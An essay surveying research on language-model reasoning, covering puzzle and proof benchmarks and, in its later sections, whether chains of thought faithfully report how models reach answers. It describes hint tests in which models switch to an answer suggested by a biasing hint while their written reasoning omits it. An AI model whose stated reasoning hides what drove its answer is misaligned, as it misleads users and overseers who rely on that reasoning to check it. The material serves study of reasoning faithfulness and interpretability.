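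In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple made puzzles like this one larger until reasoning models failed. They reported a "complete accuracy collapse" under conditions that Quanta Magazine calls surprisingly simple.

Critics objected that some of the puzzles required more text than the models could output. At ten tokens a move, the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens. They also pointed out that some items had no solution. In one puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river, with restrictions on who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. A model that recognised this would have scored the same as one that had no idea what to do.

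Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, add that puzzles with very long answers test bookkeeping more than reasoning. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a model knows the procedure but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand, it will solve seven discs 88% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and twelve discs less than 2% of the time. Its scores fall sharply even though it knows the procedure equally well throughout. The drop still matters to anyone who wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, including Tal Linzen, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's.

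Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and that he would be interested to see someone re-examine them. He blamed a peculiarity in the training of older models, which he considers obsolete, and said that GPT-5.5 and later models do not have the problem. The magazine prints no figures to support his account. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks Apple had found the limit of the models' training, an "inference horizon" that newer models have extended unevenly. His explanation, unlike Bubeck's, implies that GPT-5.5 and later models should also break down on longer puzzles, even where the answer fits comfortably within their output limit.

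Arkoudas and Batzoglou have some evidence that the best models can easily keep track of many given steps but have difficulty finding many steps in a row. They asked models to check 300 formal proofs, most of them shorter than 150 steps, and the accuracy of the twelve best models hardly depended on proof length. They also removed stretches averaging about twelve steps from 200 chains of equations and asked models to fill the gaps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 24 models tested, succeeded 82% of the time, but accuracy fell steeply for all the leading models as the gaps grew.

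### The rule the puzzle-setter had in mind

Visual analogy puzzles show a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose only the largest shape remains in each "after" grid. A program that receives the colours as numbers might instead use the rule that the shape with the highest number remains, if that also fits every pair. If the largest shape in the new grid also has the highest number, the program gets the right answer with the wrong rule, just as a pupil can correctly simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes.

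Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models excelled at a carefully designed set of such puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'", according to Quanta Magazine. The researchers could identify the shortcuts because they had asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. But the rule a model writes down may not be the one that produced its answer. A model could use the intended rule and describe a shortcut, or the reverse.

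An unintended route can also be better than the intended one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave models problems written in bare logical formulas, so that knowledge of mathematics would help little. Seventy of the problems were disguised questions about colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ. A formula such as "A13 or A14 or A15" meant that a certain point had one of the three colours, but the problems never mentioned colours or networks. In more than a dozen of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out what the formulas encoded. In one case, it found four points that were all linked to one another and based its proof on the fact that three colours are not enough for them.

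This defeated the purpose of hiding the mathematics, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou reasonably compare it to what people call insight. The argument about four linked points works in every network that contains them, whereas the colour-number trick fails if someone renumbers the colours. The insight had limits, since no model solved even 40% of the problems in which the contradiction came from counting, such as when one set of formulas required more true statements than another allowed.

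### Five tiles on a small grid

Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 × 2025 squares so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. When the side n is a perfect square, the answer is n + 2√n − 3, so a 4 × 4 grid needs five tiles. Here is one way to place them, with a letter for each tile and dots for the uncovered squares:

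```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The picture shows that these five tiles work, but showing that four would be too few takes a proof. A solver could succeed at either part of the problem and fail at the other.

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scored proofs and constructions separately. It gave ten models four attempts at each of 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. An AI judge marked the proofs. For 50 of the problems, the model also had to supply an explicit object, such as a tiling, which a program checked.

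On those 50 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 72.3% of the marks for its proofs and gave a valid construction in 75.0% of its attempts. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 earned 66.3% for its proofs and had the same 75.0% rate on constructions. On the other 50 problems, which needed only a proof, Kimi was much further behind, with 43.5% against GPT-5.5's 62.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that proving and constructing are distinct capabilities. They also note that Kimi had the higher combined score on the construction problems, 83.7% to 77.7%, when they counted only the best of the four attempts. That six-point difference is equivalent to only three of the 50 problems.

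The rules probably understate what the models can construct, because a sound construction fails if the model writes it in the wrong format. One specialised model, SU-01, lost many marks this way. But all the problems came from public contests held between 2000 and 2025, so the models may have seen solutions to some of them.

The team's analysis of the faulty proofs is better evidence about understanding than the rankings are. In 41.2% of the proofs that fell short of full marks, the main fault was that the central idea was missing. In another 20.0%, the model tried to prove the wrong thing. Most of these failures therefore came from not seeing what was central to the problem, and better writing would not have fixed them.

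### If A, then A

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also tested whether skill at proof carries over when the rules change. In natural deduction, as in everyday reasoning, one can assume something for the sake of argument and see what follows. For example, one can prove "if A, then A" by assuming A, from which A follows immediately.

Hilbert's system doesn't allow suppositions, only premises, axioms and his single rule for combining two earlier lines. The version in the study has three axioms, and two of them are enough here. With ⇒ for "if … then", and with any statements as p, q and r, the first is p ⇒ (q ⇒ p), and the second is (p ⇒ (q ⇒ r)) ⇒ ((p ⇒ q) ⇒ (p ⇒ r)). The proof of "if A, then A" now takes five lines:

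```
1. A ⇒ ((A ⇒ A) ⇒ A)                              first axiom
2. (A ⇒ ((A ⇒ A) ⇒ A)) ⇒ ((A ⇒ (A ⇒ A)) ⇒ (A ⇒ A))  second axiom
3. (A ⇒ (A ⇒ A)) ⇒ (A ⇒ A)                        from 1 and 2
4. A ⇒ (A ⇒ A)                                    first axiom
5. A ⇒ A                                          from 3 and 4
```

The prompts explained the rules of each system. The 200 problems in Hilbert's system were shorter and easier on average than the 400 in natural deduction. Models often made trivial errors in the unfamiliar notation, such as a missing bracket, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report scores from a lenient checker that repaired these errors.

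| Model | Natural deduction, strict | Natural deduction, lenient | Hilbert's system, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 97% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 12% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.5's scores fell from near-perfect to 14%, even though the second set of problems was easier on average. A person who can prove a statement in one system and knows how the two systems are related can convert the proof to the other. The deduction theorem, a classic result, gives a mechanical method for turning a proof that uses suppositions into one that doesn't. The low scores suggest that most of the models didn't use this connection. Arkoudas and Batzoglou propose an experiment to test for it but have not run it.

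The scores are weaker evidence that the models don't understand logic. No people took the test, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe Hilbert's system as essentially a machine language for deduction, which doesn't test human-style reasoning. The results may also become outdated quickly. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 23%, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71%.

### Errors that the model can recognise

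In the middle of one long proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". This is an elementary mistake, since A16 could be true and A15 false. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked GPT-5.2 about that step alone, it rejected the step and gave this counterexample.

They repeated the exercise with nine leading models, taking one faulty step from every proof that contained a logical error, for a total of 928 steps. Each model rejected all of its own faulty steps and, on average, rated them as easy to spot. The models also gave suitable counterexamples, which matters because a model could get a perfect score for rejecting faulty steps by rejecting everything.

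Models much newer than GPT-4o could tell whether premises supported a conclusion, yet they sometimes wrote the conclusion when the premises didn't support it. This resembles GPT-4o's failed rhymes and also bears on Boghossian's condition for inference.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that a competent mathematician would not make such blunders. They have no human data on this, and a tired person on the two-hundredth line of a formal proof might well make them. They also overstate how often the blunders occur. GPT-5.2 scores 0.62 on their stability index, which they read as a nearly 40% chance that one of its proofs conflicts with its own judgement of the steps. But the index includes a logarithm that magnifies small shares. Their counts show a conflict in 58 of GPT-5.2's 300 proofs, or 19%, and in 161 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, or 54%.

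Despite these failures, they consider it settled that language models can reason.

### Another proof of the same theorem

Someone who knows a subject well can often prove a theorem in more than one way. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested 13 leading models for this ability on ProofRank, a set of 382 competition problems. They compared only solutions that had passed a check for correctness and completeness.

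One measure tested whether models could write a proof by a requested method, using 445 requests based on human solutions sorted by method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did best, and it also solved the most problems overall (93.4%). The models' ranking on this measure closely followed their general accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a wrong proof counts as a failure whatever method it uses.

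Petrov and colleagues also ran each model four times on the same problem and measured how much its methods varied. More accurate models varied their methods only slightly more. When the models were asked for several methods in a single answer, the average number of distinct methods rose from 1.78 to 2.39. The new ranking of the models had almost no correlation with the earlier one (0.07), but it closely matched their ranking on proofs by a requested method (0.90). The methods a model uses unprompted are evidently a poor guide to which methods it can use, just as a pupil who always completes the square may also know the quadratic formula.

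They also asked for simpler proofs, with modest effect, and for shorter ones. Requests for brevity worked very well, but the stronger of two such prompts reduced the models' accuracy by a median of 10.9 points, and by 31.7 points in the worst case. The models had skipped nontrivial steps or asserted them without proof. Avigad's list includes telling the key step from the routine ones, and the models that lost the most accuracy were apparently bad at this, at least when pressed to be brief.

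Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, did most of the judging, including deciding whether a proof really used the requested method. It solved only 41.1% of the problems itself. Its verdicts on correctness agreed well with those of a stronger model, but there are no reference answers for checking verdicts on simplicity. And on Hamami and Morris's account, a model could understand the proof it wrote without being able to recast it in other terms.

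### Euclid from the ground up

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could cite only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the most recent models in any of these studies, went through the whole book once, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so three times.

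Li and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid. This measure is the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one cites. Proofs from different Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another, but only about 0.37 with Euclid's. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Li and colleagues call Opus's style "building from the ground up".

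Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case, where the two proofs had no citations in common. It states that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions. The AI proof starts from the definition of equal ratios, which says that a : b = c : d means that, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is, respectively, greater than, equal to or less than nd.

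A direct argument from this definition is short. It compares m(a + b) with nb. If n is no larger than m, then m(a + b) is always greater. If n is larger, the comparison is equivalent to comparing ma with (n − m)b. The same is true with c and d in place of a and b, and by assumption those comparisons agree. This is arguably a better proof than Euclid's, which assumes without proof that a certain fourth magnitude exists. Going back to the definitions is therefore not in itself a sign of poor understanding, although it could make proofs very long in a subject with many layers of theory.

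Some of the difference between the styles may arise because the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid often relies on a basic assumption without mentioning it. An AI judge, with some checking by human experts, found that 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's path at a different level of detail and 27% took a different route. The share taking a different route was 7% for Fable 5.1 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. The models still reached further back than Euclid when the researchers counted only citations of earlier propositions, so the difference in what the proofs list can't explain everything.

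Euclid's proofs are almost certainly in the models' training data, so the study doesn't test whether the models can discover proofs. But GPT-6 Astra's citations matched Euclid's exactly for only 9 of the 465 propositions, which makes plain recitation unlikely. It would be much harder to rule out Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, in which a model can recombine fragments of its training data.

The style was also hard to change. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, the effect was negligible, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Providing a table of propositions from earlier books helped slightly more. The researchers suggest that the models treated every proposition in the table as equally citable. Human mathematicians learn which results are worth citing from years of seeing others cite them.

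### Proofs that are too smooth

The last ability is explaining a proof so that someone else learns from it. In August 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture, that AI systems' spelling, grammar and formatting are close to flawless. But he said they often dwell on trivialities, pass quickly over or even obscure the most novel part of the argument, and fail to relate the result to earlier work. Najib Idrissi and Dana Moshkovitz had similar complaints about the proofs they read.

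The second round of First Proof, which Tao describes, provides better evidence than individual impressions. In this project, mathematicians set problems from their own unpublished work. Experts refereed solutions from four AI systems, using models available in May 2026, for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. So AI systems can write up research mathematics to a standard that referees accept, though a problem counted as a success if any one of the four systems met that standard.

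Tao expects the exposition to improve, but he also thinks that a proof can be "too slickly written". People who write proofs usually leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These help the reader see where to slow down, and a text that presents every step as equally easy lacks them. As a young mathematician, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, writing frustrated notes on them, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

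This complaint is about what readers learn. A system could understand a proof thoroughly and still write it up too smoothly, as people can. But readers can ask a human author where the difficulty lay and which attempts failed. Tao finds current AI systems, especially proprietary ones, quite opaque about how they solve problems. The raw chain of thought may well record their failed attempts, but the leading companies mostly keep it private.

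## What it means for stated reasoning to be faithful

Stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They wrote before chains of thought came into use and meant explanations of every kind, including heat maps that highlight the words that supposedly determined a program's output.

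Faithfulness also differs from validity. Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is prime. The model could write any of these four texts before its answer, and each could be faithful or unfaithful:

| Text | Valid? | Plausible? | Faithful if the model… | Unfaithful if the model… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 = 7 × 13, so it is not prime. | Yes | Yes | found these factors and answered from them | remembered that 91 is not prime |
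| 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91, so 91 is not prime. | Yes | Not to most people | ran this test | remembered that 91 is not prime |
| 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime. | No | Yes, to a hasty reader | tried these three numbers and stopped | copied the user's guess |
| 91 is odd, so it is prime. | No | No | treats odd numbers as prime | copied the user's guess |

The remainder test works because 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, for every odd prime p. The test with 2, 3 and 5 fails because it leaves out 7. A reader can work out both facts from the text, but the text doesn't show where the answer came from.

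For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement of explanations out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program whose heat maps highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these maps because highlighted punctuation would warn them of a mistake, but the maps would show nothing about how the program reached its answers.

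In "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg expected every explanation to fail a strict test of faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so some input will expose a difference between the two. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input.

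In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it is both procedurally correct and accurate about the model's process. By that standard, "91 is odd, so it is prime" could never be faithful, even if the model used exactly that rule. But someone trying to fix the model needs an accurate account of its bad method, so it is better to treat correctness and accuracy as separate properties.

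### The prompt, the chain and the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn the definition into a causal picture. Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the chain: P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut, P → A, by which something in the prompt affects the answer without passing through the chain. Jia and colleagues derive three conditions from this picture:

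- **Sufficiency:** the chain contains enough information to determine the answer.
- **Completeness:** for someone who knows the chain, the prompt adds no information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the chain, so that changing the chain can change the answer.

Information theory makes completeness precise. Let H(A|C) be the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the chain, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. (The bar means "given". Sufficiency requires H(A|C) to be low.) Let H(A|P,C) be the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read the prompt as well. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information of A and P:

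I(A;P|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C).

Ideally, I(A;P|C) = 0, where I stands for mutual information. This means that once C is known, A and P carry no further information about each other.

Suppose that users who ask whether 91 is prime add a guess, half of them "prime" and half "not prime", and that the model always agrees with the guess. Its chain is always "Let me try some small factors." For someone who reads only the chain, both answers are equally likely, so H(A|C) = 1. Someone who has also seen the guess knows the answer, so H(A|P,C) = 0. The difference, I(A;P|C), is one bit, which is the information the guess gives about the answer that the chain leaves out. If the model instead wrote "The user thinks it is prime, and I'll go along with that", the chain alone would reveal the answer, and I(A;P|C) would be zero.

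Transcripts alone cannot establish that a chain is necessary. Someone has to alter the chain, as in the test that changes 68 to 78 in the working for 17 × 24. A model that remembered 408 and then wrote out a correct sum has a sufficient and complete chain, since the sum ends in 408. But if the model would have answered 408 whatever sum it had written, the chain is a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that it supports an answer already settled by other means. A chain can also be necessary but incomplete, as when a model uses every line of its working but also relies on an unmentioned hint to reach its answer.

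Jia and colleagues hold that faithful reasoning has to meet all three conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For example, a user might suggest 418 for 17 × 24, and the model might write 340 + 78 = 418 and take its answer from that line. The chain determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing to it, and changing the chain would change the answer. Yet nothing in the chain reveals that the 78 is there because of the user's suggestion. The conditions test whether the relevant information passes through the text, and it can do so in a form that hides where it came from.

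These quantities are also difficult to measure in a real model. One of the team's methods blocks the answer's access to the prompt and calculates how far the answer probabilities shift. If blocking revealed the true probabilities given the chain alone, the average shift, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, would equal I(A;P|C). But the model may never have been trained with part of its input blocked. The corresponding measure of necessity, which blocks the chain instead, ranked two models in the opposite order from what the team expected based on how often each had acknowledged using a hint. The team therefore relies mainly on estimating how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the chain.

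The same idea can apply to single steps. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps that a step logically needs with those that affect the model's prediction of it. In the working for 17 × 24, the line 340 + 68 = 408 needs only the two products. If the earlier remark that 24 = 20 + 4 still affects how the model writes that line after the products have been written, Liu and colleagues count that influence as unfaithful. They found only a weak or inconsistent link between such unfaithfulness and whether the final answer was correct. Their measure may be too strict, since an earlier line can influence a later one harmlessly, for example through its notation.

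### Working memory and report

A chain of thought can serve as working memory that a model uses to reach its answer, without describing how the model reaches it. Similarly, a carpenter needs pencil marks on a plank to make the cut, but the marks don't describe how the carpenter worked out where to put them.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that we should see the chain of thought as working memory. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. A sensible solver would write down partial results, doing several calculations mentally for each, and might use private abbreviations, so someone watching the board could easily misunderstand it.

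In their notation, Sₖ is the text after the model has added k tokens, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding to the end:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ).

Each new token depends only on the text so far, so the text is the state of the computation, just as the position on a chessboard is the state of a game. The text has to contain what the next step needs, but it does not have to record how the model reached that state.

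Levy and colleagues' main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, a program multiplies each number so far by its counterpart in the reversed list and adds the products, so 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. A program that writes down one number at a time needs all the earlier ones, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42, because it leaves out the multiplication. Levy and colleagues use the term "misconception of completeness" for the belief that the written steps are the whole computation.

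They also warn against assuming that a model uses its written reasoning with the same meaning a reader finds in it. A program could add 10 to every number before writing it down and subtract 10 before using it. Its working memory would then contain 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and it would work just as well. Similarly, a model's "I need to reconsider this approach" might function as a signal for something unrelated to reconsidering.

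This is a good account of how a text can be useful without being an explanation. Levy and colleagues also claim, without qualification, that chains of thought are not faithful explanations, which is harder to defend. Experiments have found that many chains omit something that influenced the answer, but they don't show that every chain does so to a serious degree. The Catalan program could have written out its multiplications, and its text would then have been both working memory and a fair report.

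Levy and colleagues consider why models might use words in their ordinary sense. Training on enormous amounts of human writing may bias models towards ordinary usage, and an elaborate private code would take extra computation. The researchers leave open whether the same text can serve both the model and a reader well, since the notes most useful for the model's next step may be hard for anyone else to follow.

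### One shuffle at a time

Some problems seem to require working memory because of how transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, process text. A transformer has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers for every token, based on what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. A longer prompt adds more computation in parallel, but the number of steps that must happen one after another stays the same. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, has 94 layers, so it goes through 94 rounds of this computation before it outputs a token, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

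Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so that pass can start from a result that the previous pass used all its layers to compute.

Composing permutations shows why this matters. Five cups stand in a row, and a list of instructions rearranges them:

```
Start                       A B C D E
Swap the first two          B A C D E
Move the first to the end   A C D E B
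Swap second and fourth      A E D C B
Reverse the first three     D E A C B
```

With the rows written out, each instruction takes one easy operation on the row above. A model that has to name the first cup immediately must process the whole list in a single pass. It could save time by combining neighbouring instructions. The first two together move the second cup to the end, and the last two exchange the first pair of cups with the second pair. Ten rounds of combining in pairs reduce 1,000 instructions to one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

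In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among the five. With written steps, they solved it well, even with few layers. To check whether the steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without receiving them back as input. Those models couldn't do the task well.

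Theorists have worked out how the range of problems an idealised transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it may write. Without any steps, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A circuit of simple gates can solve these problems in a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if each gate can take a majority vote over many inputs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, showed that a few written steps add little and that the benefit starts when the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length. The table gives the main results collected in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026). These results rest on slightly different assumptions about the network.

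| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

The theory depends partly on the conjecture that composing permutations of five items lies outside TC⁰, which most experts believe but nobody had proved when Li and colleagues wrote. The results also concern what a transformer could do with ideal settings, and training may not find those settings. The limits don't rule out success on particular cases, either. The computer scientist Daniel Hsu says in Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, "There might be special cases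 of the problem that it could handle just fine." A model with 94 layers that had learned to combine instructions in pairs might handle quite long lists without writing anything. So the theory shows that written steps must become necessary at some length, but not that a given model needed them for a given answer.

### Dots instead of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a model can need extra text even when the words in it don't matter. They gave a small transformer lists of numbers and asked whether any three added up to zero, adding each column of digits separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because the first digits add up to 10 and so do the second digits. One can solve the problem by writing down the sum of every pair (11, 74, 28, 83, 37, 90) and looking for a third number in the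 list that cancels one of them. Here 10 cancels 90, the sum of 73 and 27.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" replaced a model's written sums with a row of dots. On lists of twelve three-digit entries, the model was right every time with the dots, but only 66% of the time, close to guessing, when it had to answer at once. With most of the network frozen, accuracy rose with the number of dots the model could use, which suggests that it was calculating at those positions.

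Dots can help because the model computes a set of numbers at each position, whatever the token is. One position can add up one pair and another position a different pair, and the answer can then draw on all the sums. The whiteboard picture leaves this out. Levy and colleagues are right that the model could recompute these internal numbers from the text, so the text still determines them. But a person who reads the question and a row of dots can't see the model's intermediate results.

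However, a dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so feeding it back in doesn't carry a result to the model's first layer. Dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots stays within TC⁰. If the conjecture about permutations is right, no number of dots can replace writing out the arrangements of the cups on long lists.

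The small model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions made up of independent sums. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71%, no better than without them. When each step in the written solutions was chosen based on earlier results, as is usual in human reasoning, the skill failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. Commercial models from 2023 did no better with filler than without it.

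More recent models do gain from filler text, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and required an immediate answer. Adding dots or a counting sequence after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When the question asked for the sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

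Brauer and colleagues tested whether the filler mattered by copying the model's internal numbers at the filler positions for one question into its processing of a second question. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer in 13% of the one-fact cases, and that answer became much more likely in many others. So the dots held information about the specific question.

But better scores with filler don't always mean hidden reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models and found gains from filler of up to 13 percentage points, less than ordinary written steps achieve. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B kept its gain even when the researchers blocked attention from the filler to the question, so the model can't have been working on the question at those positions. The researchers suggest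 that the filler may have helped by changing how the model distributes its attention.

### Training on the wrong steps

Incorrect steps, unlike dots, can be mistaken for reasons. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced the correct steps for a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and according to Quanta Magazine, this didn't reduce the model's performance. Barez and colleagues describe the replacement as part of the training, with models that learned from random or corrupted steps doing about as well as models that learned from correct ones. A model trained only on correct steps also sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution.

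This shows that a model can learn to produce steps that read like a derivation but whose meaning helps it no more than dots would. It doesn't show that models trained on meaningful steps ignore the meaning. The result also comes from a formal task in a controlled setting. If the model could solve that task in one pass, or by working in parallel at many positions, it didn't need to carry results forward in the text.

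In the permutation task, by contrast, a model that composes a long list of shuffles has to carry each arrangement forward, and if the theory is right, steps that are irrelevant to the arrangement can't do that. The text would have to contain the information, though possibly in a private code, like the Catalan numbers with 10 added to each.

### Against calling it thinking

Kambhampati's group argued against describing intermediate tokens in human terms in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Kambhampati calls the tokens "mumblings". The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a similar worry in 1976, when he complained that programmers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assume what they need to show. He told them to call it "G0034" and see whether they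 could still convince anyone that it understood something.

Names such as "chain of thought" encourage readers to treat the text as a report before anyone has tested it. "Mumblings" also prejudges the question, by suggesting that the words barely matter. Kambhampati has an argument for that view as well. He told Quanta Magazine that a language model would find it much harder to describe the reasoning step by step before giving the solution than to just guess the solution. That may be true of easy questions, but the reverse is true for a long list of shuffles, where the model can easily write each step but fails when it has to guess the final arrangement.

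Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the critical papers of 2025 as "scientific" only in "big, big air quotes". But the only specific fault he named was in Apple's puzzle experiments, and it doesn't affect the results on corrupted steps. William Merrill, who worked on both the theory of written steps and the dots, says "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." His position fits all of this evidence, though chains could still usually be meaningful.

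Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was 16 of 42 in medical AI and 17 of 27 in work on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. They argue that this trust is misplaced, partly because a transformer may recall a fact, recognise a pattern and carry out a calculation all at once, while a single line of text can describe at most one of these. They ask researchers to test whether altering the steps changes the answer, but add that even a chain that passes may leave out other causes of the answer.

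The argument from parallel processing shows that a chain will be incomplete, which Jacovi and Goldberg expected of every explanation. Only experiments can show whether what the chain leaves out is important, and Barez and colleagues admit that much of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from smaller models.

One view is that faithfulness often doesn't matter. A textbook argument for a diagnosis can help a doctor check it, even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases in its training data. But if the argument only makes the diagnosis likely, the doctor also needs to know how closely those cases resemble this patient's.

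## Experiments that alter the question or the steps

A reader can't see whether a model copied its answer from somewhere. A researcher can find out by giving the model something to copy and checking whether its chain of thought mentions it. Researchers call this a hint test, and it starts with an ordinary multiple-choice question:

```
Which of these numbers is prime?
(A) 87   (B) 91   (C) 97   (D) 119
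```

When the researcher asks this without a hint, the model answers C, which is right, since 87 is 3 × 29, 91 is 7 × 13 and 119 is 7 × 17. The researcher then asks again in a new conversation, adding that a Stanford professor of number theory believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the professor's opinion probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. The researcher then reads the chain of thought. A chain that includes something like "the professor is an expert, so I'll go with B" acknowledges the hint, while one that contains only "91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime" is counted as unfaithful.

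Only switches to the hinted answer count. The score is

faithfulness rate = (switches in which the chain acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer).

A gullible model that always admits to following the hint scores 100%, and a model that ignores every hint has no score at all.

### Twelve models and a Stanford professor

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as a positional pattern in the answers to the worked examples or a suggestion from an authority figure. The models' answers followed these features, but their chains of thought did not mention them.

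In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates modestly before they levelled off.

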